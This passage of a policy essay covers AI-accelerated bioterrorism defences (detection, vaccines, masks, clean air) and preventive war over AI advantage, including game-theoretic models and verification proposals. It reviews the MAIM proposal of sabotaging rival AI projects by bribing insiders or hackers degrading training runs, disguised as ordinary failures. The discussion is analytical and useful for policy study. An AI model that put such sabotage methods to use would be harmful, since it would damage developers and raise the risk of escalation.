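*Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes an American commission that wants the government to detect "the widest possible array of biological threats" early. Since 2003 the United States has run BioWatch, a narrower system of air samplers in more than 30 cities. Technicians collect the filters and test them for a short list of agents, which takes 12 to 36 hours. In its first decade, BioWatch raised more than a hundred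 alarms over naturally occurring microbes and none over an attack.

A newer method is to sequence all the genetic material in sewage samples or swabs from travellers. Nobody has to guess the disease in advance, and AI could help to pick out sequences that are unfamiliar or becoming more common unusually fast. But a rare virus makes up very little of the genetic material in a sample, so catching an outbreak while it is small requires a lot of sequencing in many places, even in years without outbreaks.

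Early warning is only useful if officials act on it. In early 2020, many governments knew about the new virus for weeks before they did much, because acting would have been expensive and they were unsure how bad it would be. AI might improve the forecasts, but officials would still have to decide to act on them, for example by closing airports.

### Faster vaccines and drugs

AI could help most by shortening the slow steps in developing and making vaccines and drugs. It might predict which vaccine designs will fail before anyone tests them in people, find better ways to run the factories that make them, or suggest which existing drugs to try. Existing drugs have a large advantage because doctors already know their side effects and companies already make them. In June 2020, three months after starting a large trial, British researchers found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths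 among COVID-19 patients on ventilators by about a third.

That result came from treating thousands of patients and counting how many survived. A defender has to show that a medicine is safe before giving it to millions of healthy people, while an attacker has no such obligation. This is probably the most important reason to think AI will speed up attack more than defence. An attacker cannot fully test its weapon either, but unlike a vaccine maker, it can do without the test if it does not care about the exact result.

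Governments can do some of the slow work in advance by testing vaccines against each of the main families of viruses, keeping factories running between emergencies and agreeing on how to conduct trials. Anthropic (2026) calls for public investment of this general kind in a policy framework published in June, arguing that it would make a biological attack harder to carry out. Such investment is easy to cut when no disease is spreading. In August 2025 the American health department began winding down 22 projects, worth almost 500 million dollars, to develop mRNA vaccines, the type Moderna had produced so quickly.

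### Masks and clean air

Good masks and air filters stop particles regardless of which virus they carry, so they would work just as well against a virus that AI had redesigned to evade vaccines. An N95 mask, the standard type for American health workers, filters out at least 95 percent of the particles that are hardest to catch, but it protects less if it fits badly or people take it off. In March 2020 the American government estimated that it might need 3.5 billion of these masks in a severe pandemic year, and its stockpile held about 1 percent of that number. Reusable masks would reduce the number needed. At an assumed price of 30 dollars each, supplying one to each of 50 million essential workers would cost 1.5 billion dollars.

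Clean indoor air has the further advantage that people do not have to do anything. In the usual model of infection in a shared room, the chance of catching a disease is

1 − e^(−k/Q),

where Q is the rate at which the room receives clean air, and k depends on how infectious the people in it are and how long everyone stays. If the chance is 20 percent to begin with, doubling the supply of clean air reduces it to about 11 percent, and multiplying it by six reduces it to just under 4. The model assumes that air mixes evenly, so it overstates the protection for someone sitting next to the infected person.

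Evidence from real buildings is encouraging but thin. A study of more than 10,000 classrooms in the Italian region of Marche found about 80 percent fewer COVID-19 infections in those with the strongest mechanical ventilation. But only a few hundred of the classrooms had mechanical ventilation, and their schools may have differed from the rest in other ways. Certain kinds of ultraviolet light might disinfect air more cheaply than fans and filters, but researchers are still studying how well they work in occupied rooms and how safe they are over many years.

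Masks and clean air do little against diseases that spread by food, water or insects. Refitting a country's buildings would also take decades at the normal pace of construction, so a government has to start paying for it long before an attack looks likely, when the need seems less urgent. The same air filters would also reduce ordinary flu every winter.

### Will defence catch up?

People who expect attackers to keep the advantage point out that attackers choose the disease, time and place. They also expect the tools to spread. CSIS argues that barriers to bioterrorism are already falling and will fall faster as AI and biotechnology improve. The biologist Kevin Esvelt similarly warned in 2022 that thousands of people might eventually be able to start a pandemic. He was still fairly hopeful about defence, provided that governments relied on early detection, good masks and germ-killing light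 rather than vaccines, which he thought a fast pandemic would outrun.

Others expect demand for medicine to favour the defender. The bioengineer in War on the Rocks thinks AI tools for biology are "on track to deliver cures before harms", since companies and hospitals have far more reason than weapons programmes to pay for these tools. This is plausible for drugs against known diseases, where there is a market, but less convincing for a vaccine that no patient will buy because the virus does not yet exist.

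Garfinkel and Dafoe's idea that investment can help attackers at first and defenders later could apply to biological weapons. But it assumes that both sides invest, and governments have tended to spend heavily on pandemics while they last and then lose interest.

Much of this disagreement is about quantities that researchers could measure:

| Measurement | Evidence so far | Result that would favour defence |
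|---|---|---|
| Gain from AI for trained scientists doing practical work | Very little in public | Larger gains in developing treatments than in making pathogens more dangerous |
| How different a working AI-designed virus can be from known ones | At least 92 percent identical, in viruses of bacteria | Existing immunity and vaccines still give some protection |
| Share of a city infected before anyone notices a new disease | Varies widely, and few places look for unknown diseases | A small fraction of 1 percent |
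| Time from detection until most people have a vaccine | More than a year for COVID-19 | A few months |
| Infections that masks and clean air prevent in ordinary use | Promising, mostly from observational studies | Enough to stop an epidemic without a shutdown |

The meaning of "enough" in the last row depends on the disease. For the epidemic to shrink, precautions have to prevent more than two-thirds of infections if each infected person would otherwise infect three others, and more than nine-tenths if each would infect ten. Cleaner air combined with some mask-wearing might reach the two-thirds threshold, but would be unlikely to reach nine-tenths.

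Nobody has measured the most important of these, the gain for trained scientists, on anything like the scale of the trial with novices, because a realistic trial would ask experts to make a pathogen more dangerous. That would be reckless, so researchers have to use harmless substitutes and guess how well the results carry over. Governments could run more revealing tests in secret, but their rivals would have good reason to mistake such tests for a weapons programme.

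### Could a strong defence alarm a rival?

Defences that protect a country from an enemy's disease also protect it from its own. A country with clean air in every building and a vaccine factory on standby would suffer less blowback from releasing a contagious agent. It would not need to immunise its people in secret, because it could truthfully say it was preparing for the next flu.

In the earlier example, a state that would be hard to identify as the attacker had a loss of 30 from blowback and an expected loss of 9 from retaliation, which made F = 39. It would hold back if it could gain 30 from an attack. If it builds defences that halve the harm from any epidemic, blowback falls to 15 and F to 24, so the attack becomes worthwhile. If its rival builds the same defences, the gain from attacking also halves, to 15, and the state again has reason to hold back.

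In this example, the danger comes from one side being protected while the other is not. McNamara's argument against defending cities from missiles was similar, but a missile shield protects its owner from nuclear retaliation, unlike an air filter. If the rival had secure nuclear forces and would probably identify the attacker, better biological defences would change the attacker's calculation very little. In the same example with a one in two chance of identification, halving the blowback reduces F only from 75 to 60, still twice what the state could gain.

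Some defences also alarm rival states more than others. Filters in schools and spare capacity in vaccine factories have obvious peaceful uses, and no government seems to have treated another's ventilation as a threat. A large order of vaccine against a disease that nobody is catching is harder to explain. Research that makes a virus more dangerous in order to prepare a vaccine against it is the most worrying, because from outside it looks the same as weapons work. Russia's accusations against the United States have mostly concerned laboratories.

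A country that wanted better defences without frightening its rivals could start with measures that work against every disease, and share them. It could publish the designs of its detection systems, sell its masks abroad and help other countries build vaccine factories. Sharing would do little to weaken its security, because a rival cannot use masks or air filters as weapons. It would also protect the country itself, since an epidemic that a neighbour stops early never reaches its own cities. Sharing the AI models that design vaccines would be harder to justify, because some of the same models could help to design a virus.

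## Attacking before a rival's AI advantage arrives

Masks and vaccines can protect a state against a disease, but not against the other weapons that a rival's AI might help invent. If AI sped up military research as a whole, one country might acquire several new weapons within a few years, leaving its rivals little time to prepare for any of them. A government that expects this has a reason to launch a preventive attack before its position gets worse.

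### Why a rising state cannot promise restraint

War kills people and destroys property, so two states could both do better by agreeing in advance to roughly the division a war would produce. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) showed that such a settlement exists under very broad conditions, and asked why rational leaders would fail to reach it.

One reason is that states hide their strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake without revealing how it planned to win.

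The other reason is what Fearon calls a commitment problem. Two states may agree on all the facts and still not trust each other to keep a bargain, because nobody can enforce it. Suppose a rising state offers a declining one generous terms. The declining state knows that the rising state will want better terms once it is stronger. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that the declining state therefore uses its power to "lock in a higher payoff while it still has the chance". This can happen even if neither side is greedy or misinformed.

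Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, gives a condition under which a shift in power must lead to war. Roughly, the amount that one side could secure by fighting has to grow more in a single period than the two sides would save by staying at peace. The shift must therefore be large and fast relative to the losses war would cause, so not every shift leads to war.

Powell finds the same problem in disputes over things that are sources of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Advanced chips are probably a modern example. A government that makes concessions on chips this year may face a stronger rival with further demands next year.

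### A worked example

Suppose two states dispute something worth 10 a year for ten years, or 100 in total. A war would decide who gets everything that remains, and each side would lose 10 by fighting it. The declining state has an even chance of winning a war this year, so fighting now is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to it.

If the declining state's chance of winning falls to 40 percent next year, the rising state could get 0.6 × 90 − 10 = 44 by fighting then, and would not settle for less. That would leave up to 46 for the declining state. If the declining state also kept all 10 from this year, peace could bring it 56, which is more than the 40 it could expect from attacking now.

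If the declining state's chance of winning falls to 10 percent, however, the rising state could secure 0.9 × 90 − 10 = 71 of the 90 at stake next year, leaving at most 19 for the declining state. Even if the rising state also gave up the whole 10 at stake this year, the declining state could expect no more than 29 from peace. It attacks because it expects more than that from war now.

| Declining state's chance of winning next year | Cost of war to each side | Value of fighting now | Most it could get from peace |
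|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 10 | 40 | 56 |
| 10 percent | 10 | 40 | 29 |
| 10 percent | 200 | −150 | 100 |
| Zero, and the rising state has escaped retaliation | 200 this year, but nothing for the rising state next year | −150 | 10 |

The second row represents a state that expects its rival to acquire a weapon it can't defend against. The third row adds nuclear retaliation, so the rising state could no longer gain anything by fighting next year. It therefore has no credible threat to back a demand for better terms, and the shift in power hardly matters.

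The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. If the declining state's chance of winning fell by ten points a year, from 50 to 10 percent, peace would remain possible throughout in this example, because each year the state could still get more by waiting than by fighting.

In the last row, the rising state expects to find a way to escape retaliation. The declining state can then hope for only 10 from peace, but that is still far better than a nuclear war now. Instead of full-scale war, it could launch a limited attack on the rival's AI facilities. If the attack would preserve the present balance, worth 50, but might lead to a nuclear war costing 200, it is worthwhile when the chance of nuclear war is below 20 percent. If the attack has only an even chance of stopping the project, the limit falls to 10 percent. A government's decision could therefore depend on its guesses about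 whether an attack it has never tried would work and how the rival would respond.

### The argument that AI could cause such a shift

The physicist Mark Gubrud anticipated much of this argument in a 1997 conference paper on nanotechnology. He was concerned that factories able to build copies of themselves could increase military production so fast that a small head start would become overwhelming, which would reward an early attack. If capacity doubled every week, for example, a state that started ten weeks before its rival would have about a thousand times as much, until it ran short of energy or materials. Nobody has built such factories, but arguments about AI that helps design better AI have the same structure, because growth that feeds on itself turns a small lead into a large one.

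In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply this reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks. They say it could speed up every future military innovation and might produce two kinds of "superweapons". Some would let a state dominate its rivals without affecting their nuclear forces, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. Others would give a state a "strategic monopoly" by removing the threat of nuclear retaliation, such as sensors that make the oceans transparent to reveal submarines, AI that finds every mobile launcher, or effective missile defences. They do not estimate how likely any of these weapons is.

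Katzke and Futerman make a conditional argument. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, they reason, then rivals have good grounds to attack the project before it is finished. The leading state could avoid this in only three ways:

- **Its rivals do not understand what is at stake.** In that case they are not racing either, and the leading state has no need to hurry.
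- **Its rivals do not know how close it is.** This would be hard to arrange, because they can monitor energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
- **Its rivals think they may win.** The race would then be so close that nobody could spare the time to make the AI safe.

The leading state will not keep its lead if rivals can steal its work, but preventing that theft gives them more reason to attack.

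The argument is persuasive if AI gives one state a decisive advantage, but Katzke and Futerman assume this and do not try to prove it. They accept that gradual progress would probably not produce such an advantage, since other states would have time to keep up. The argument therefore probably requires rapid progress, which is close to Powell's condition, and experts disagree about whether AI will meet it. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage forecasts that AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Karl Mueller of RAND does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and thinks that armies and economies would need more than a few years to absorb it. Both could be right, because a country can have excellent AI for years before it has many new weapons. On Mueller's timetable, the shift would look more like the first row of the table than the second.

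### Could AI remove the threat of retaliation?

The most dangerous case depends on a state escaping nuclear retaliation. Fearon gives the fullest argument against this possibility in the 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at nearly the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform as planned.

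Better AI would help an attacker plan a disarming strike, but the attacker could not test the plan. Engineers can improve an air traffic system because it runs every day and they can see what goes wrong, whereas a disarming strike happens once, against an opponent who is trying to spoil it. The attacker could run simulations, but each would rest on assumptions about the opponent that nobody could check in advance. Even if the plan would succeed, the planners could not give a leader a trustworthy estimate of the odds.

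Some of the missing information is also impossible for an AI to work out, however intelligent it is. Fearon imagines a general who privately tosses a coin to choose between routes of attack. An AI without access to the room cannot know the route until the general gives the order. The crew of a mobile launcher could choose its hiding places the same way.

He also draws on Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who argues that no computer could combine the data from all the sensors well enough for such a strike. Even if two sensors each detect only 20 objects, there are about 2.4 billion billion ways to pair up the detections. Fast methods can find the best match for two sensors, but no known method always does so quickly for three or more. Geist concludes that even AGI couldn't solve the problem, which may be too strong, because an approximate answer might be enough for an attacker. But decoys make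 the approximations worse, and the defender can keep adding them.

Fearon lists many other countermeasures:

- **Hiding submarines elsewhere.** If the oceans became transparent, the United States could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, and Russia could use Lake Baikal, where enemy anti-submarine forces could not reach them.
- **Avoiding missile defences.** A state could use missiles that change course unpredictably, underwater drones, or small nuclear devices smuggled into the rival's territory in advance.
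- **Protecting communications.** It could disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks more thoroughly, and rely on printed code tables. A cyberattack on these systems would probably do only temporary damage, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons.

Some of these measures would themselves be dangerous. Nuclear devices hidden in foreign cities, for example, could go off by accident or fall into the wrong hands. Fearon accepts that restoring a secure deterrent might be costly and risky, but thinks a determined state could do it.

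If he is right, even an enormous economic lead would give a state only limited power over a nuclear-armed rival. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so the side that cares more can win even if it is much weaker.

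Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani similarly concluded in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that nuclear deterrence would probably survive AI. They considered whether AI could find a rival's nuclear weapons, disable the systems that control them or shoot down its missiles.

Pimpale's essay on AI and nuclear strikes takes the opposite view. It argues that many cheap sensors could find most of the launchers and many cheap interceptors could stop most of the missiles that survive, so neither has to be perfect. Suppose a rival has 100 launchers with one missile each, and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each launcher. The chance of destroying all 100 is only about 0.6 percent. If interceptors then stop 90 percent of the surviving missiles, the chance that none gets through rises to about 61 percent.

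This calculation is a serious reply to anyone who treats the two tasks separately, but its result depends heavily on its assumptions. Even on the favourable figures, with interceptors stopping 90 percent of the surviving missiles, the attacker would face a 39 percent chance that at least one nuclear missile got through. If the interceptors stopped only half, that chance would rise to about 92 percent. An attacker can test one interceptor against one missile, but cannot rehearse against the rival's whole force and its decoys. The calculation also assumes that each failure is independent, while one software fault could affect every interceptor.

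Much of the disagreement is about timing. Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed if the other side's forces stayed as they are, but expects the other side to adapt. Pimpale's case is strongest if the leading state could build sensors and interceptors faster than its rival could respond. The rival would need well over a decade to develop a new class of missile submarine, but could build decoys and disperse its launchers much sooner. It would also have some warning, since the leading state could hardly hide the production of interceptors in the numbers needed.

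### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Hendrycks and colleagues think that states can prevent a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state would first spy on its rival's AI projects. If it found a dangerous one, it could bribe insiders or send hackers to degrade the training, so that the finished model performed worse than its developers expected. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and finally to missile strikes on data centres. Because every state would expect its rivals to respond with sabotage, none would start a dangerous project.

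*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the attacker has the advantage. It holds that the leading AI powers are already in a state of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which each is deterred from seeking AI dominance because rivals could sabotage its projects. A state could try to bury its data centres, but construction would take three to five times as long as usual, the total bill could reach several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in. The paper recommends that states agree not to build such defences, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. It also recommends building data centres far from cities, making clear which projects would provoke an attack, and developing better cyberattacks so that states don't have to use missiles.

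Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, published a critical commentary on the MAIM strategy in 2025. The strategy's weakest point is its comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence can work without anyone using force, but under MAIM a state would have to use force first, against research that has not yet hurt anyone. The usual arguments that deterrence keeps the peace do not automatically apply to such a preventive attack, or to the threat of one.

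The trigger for the attack is also hard to define. A nuclear explosion is easy to recognise, but from outside, a training run meant to produce superintelligence may look like one meant to produce a better office assistant. A state with a low threshold for attacking would hit ordinary commercial projects, but raising the threshold might make it act too late.

Threats of sabotage can also be hard to make believable, because the attacker may rely on a software flaw or a bribed engineer, either of which would become useless if revealed. Hendrycks and colleagues count the unpredictability of training runs as an advantage, because saboteurs can disguise their work as ordinary failures. But a government could also mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage, particularly if its rival had publicly threatened it.

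Proponents of sabotaging a rival's AI program cite the computer worm Stuxnet as a precedent. It damaged about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz around 2009 and 2010, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Iran did not go to war over the attack, but it replaced the machines, and its stock of enriched uranium continued to grow. The case suggests that covert sabotage can avoid escalation, at least against a weaker state, but may cause only a short delay. Such a delay would matter more in an AI race if progress were very fast, although a rival that discovered the sabotage could repair the damage and guard its AI program more carefully.

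### Would a state really attack?

Mueller argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that leaders with a motive to attack must still decide that an attack is a good idea given its likely consequences. The target state can influence that decision by protecting its facilities, threatening to retaliate, or offering something that makes peace more attractive. A threat to retaliate is credible against a missile strike, but less so against sabotage that the target cannot trace.

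China might not want to attack. Mueller suggests that its leaders could let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, copy the results, and try to put them to better use. Bombing the laboratories would destroy the work they hoped to copy. They might also doubt whether Washington could control an AI system built by a private company.

The leading state could also have a motive to attack. In a 2025 RAND working paper that Mueller cites, Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash consider preventive attack by a state that already has AGI and wants to stop others from catching up. The leader would be acting from strength, but it would still attack because it expected its advantage to shrink, which is the usual reason for preventive attack.

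Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that fear of superintelligence will lead to preventive war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. The two leading countries both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over research that looks harmless. But they also think that a government might accept some risk of nuclear war, as Kennedy did over Cuba, if it saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Leaders who are complacent now could therefore become alarmed quite suddenly.

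History broadly supports their doubts. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. None of the three countries had nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb, and decided against it. Some American officials argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance much, which in Powell's terms means the shift was too small to justify preventing it by force. None of these cases involved a shift like the one some people expect from AI, so they are better evidence of how nuclear weapons restrain attackers than of how strong the temptation to attack might become.

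Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about the race to build advanced AI where the players who fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence because the players knew the game was about transformative AI, whereas real leaders might not believe AI will be transformative, and because losing a game has few consequences.

An attack might also fail to achieve much. After the 1981 bombing, Iraq expanded its nuclear programme and hid it better. AI may be even more resilient in some respects, because researchers and their ideas can survive the loss of a building, and engineers can keep copies of a finished model in many places. Chips are harder to replace. Factories in Taiwan make a large share of the most advanced ones, and China claims the island. Mueller notes that either side might attack the other's AI industry during a war over Taiwan, even if AI did little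 to cause the war.

A government that would never bomb a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia might still be willing to corrupt a training run or bribe an engineer. Covert sabotage like this has a much lower chance of lasting success, but it also carries a much lower risk of escalation. That makes it the most likely form of preventive action, although the public might not hear of it for years.

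### Quick reactions in a crisis

Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, considers a planned attack unlikely and thinks the greater risk comes from mutual fear during an intense crisis or the first days of a war. Rendall and colleagues also warn that pressure to decide quickly could be strongest when officials face huge amounts of AI-generated data and have little time to check it.

Fearon's 1995 article gives a simple test for when the advantage of going first becomes too great for peace. Let a state's chance of winning be *f* if it attacks first and *s* if it waits to be attacked, and measure each side's cost of war as a share of what is at stake. According to Fearon, no peaceful division can last if

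f − s > the two sides' combined costs.

Suppose that going first raises a state's chance of winning from 40 to 70 percent, and that each side would lose 10 percent of the stake's value by fighting. The advantage of going first is then worth 30 percent of the stake, more than the combined loss of 20 percent, so at least one side will be tempted to attack however the stake is divided. If both sides can retaliate with nuclear weapons, the losses are many times the value of the stake, and the advantage of going first no longer exceeds them.

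He doubted that this extreme case explains many real wars. Even in July 1914, when European leaders greatly overestimated the benefits of attacking first, he found no sign that they thought these benefits made war inevitable. They had been at peace with the same weapons until then. He thought it more plausible that a first-strike advantage leaves fewer settlements that both sides will keep, which makes other disputes harder to resolve. AI could have this effect in a dispute over Taiwan without causing it.

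Cyberattacks could make war more or less likely. According to Rendall and colleagues, a state might enter a confrontation without realising that its rival had already broken into its systems, so both sides could expect to win. Fearon points out that a state that suspects such a break-in would lose confidence in its complicated plans and might be less willing to start a war. Misplaced confidence probably matters more before a crisis, when officials are not looking for break-ins, and doubt when a commander has to promise that an attack will work. But a government that doubts its communications may also worry that it will soon be unable to retaliate, which is a reason to attack sooner.

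Handing decisions to machines would leave less time to correct a mistake. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet Dead Hand as evidence that a state might automate nuclear launch, and think this could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. An AI system might be calmer than a frightened general, but it might also miss something a person would notice or be fooled by a deception an adversary had designed for it.

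A hasty launch and a planned attack call for different remedies. A state can do much on its own to prevent a hasty launch by making its forces able to survive an attack and giving its leaders time to think. These measures cannot remove the fear that leads a rival to plan an attack, because that fear depends on what the rival expects the state to do with its AI in the future.

### Agreements that might reduce the fear

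A commitment problem is less severe if the rising state can make its promise enforceable, or if the shift in power is smaller or slower. For AI rivals, this would mean limiting the most dangerous projects, sharing some of the benefits, or letting the other side see enough to be confident that no sudden leap is coming.

Katzke and Futerman think states could agree to limits because the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. In their illustration, each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0.

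On these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. The low score for racing alone reflects a belief that the winner might start a war, lose control of its AI or damage its own democracy. A government that worried less about these dangers, and scored racing alone at 9, would hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. If it scored racing alone above 10, it would race however much it trusted its rival. The chances of an agreement therefore depend partly on whether both governments come to see winning as dangerous.

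Rival states would also need a way to check compliance. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because they think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from ordinary commercial AI and would not be integrated into the economy. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe take nearly the opposite view in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. They say civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets. They call this a "dead zone" for arms control.

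The two views partly concern different things. Inspectors might be able to recognise an exceptionally large training run by its chips and electricity use, but they would find it much harder to learn whether an existing model was also being used to plan military operations. A limit on the size of training runs therefore looks more practical than a limit on military use. But it would not last forever. Rendall and colleagues warn that better algorithms will probably let developers build superintelligence with widely available hardware, which inspectors could not easily count.

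Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognise through an "AI cartel", a group of leading states and companies that would set common standards such as verifiable watermarks or distinct hardware for military systems. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, including access to government contracts and foreign markets. The standards could reassure a rival about openly declared systems, but a state planning a surprise would have strong reason to leave its systems unmarked.

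Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could carry out inspections, though they call the idea speculative. A program that both sides trusted would examine the code inside a data centre and report only whether the facility was obeying the rules. Restricting the program to that answer could protect secrets that a human inspector would remember. Each side would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the program.

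Greater openness may not calm rivals. Sarah Kreps, in her contribution to the volume, thinks the main danger is a long period in which neither side knows how far the other has got, and that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it encourages developers to neglect safety and security. Powell's condition supports Brundage, since a faster shift is harder to compensate for. Powell's account of 1939 also suggests that transparency can lead to war. He argues that Britain went to war once it became more certain of what Hitler wanted and concluded that it could not live with his demands. Openness would help if both rivals were exaggerating the threat, but it could do harm if one of them really was about to gain a decisive advantage.

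The dialogue on AI that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is still far from any of these proposals. Its planned channel for reporting AI incidents could still be useful in a crisis. If a training run failed or an AI system attacked a foreign network, one government could ask the other what had happened before deciding that it was sabotage. But the channel would do little to reduce the fear that motivates a preventive attack, because incident reports do not show what a rival will soon be able to build.

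The dispute over chips makes that fear harder to address. China may see American restrictions on advanced chips as an attempt to make the US advantage permanent. Relaxing the controls could reassure China, but it would also strengthen a rival that could later ask for more. The two governments could start with a smaller step that does not affect who is ahead, such as promising not to launch cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command systems. Neither could fully verify the promise, but each would have a reason to keep it, because a rival that fears for its ability to retaliate is more likely to launch by mistake.
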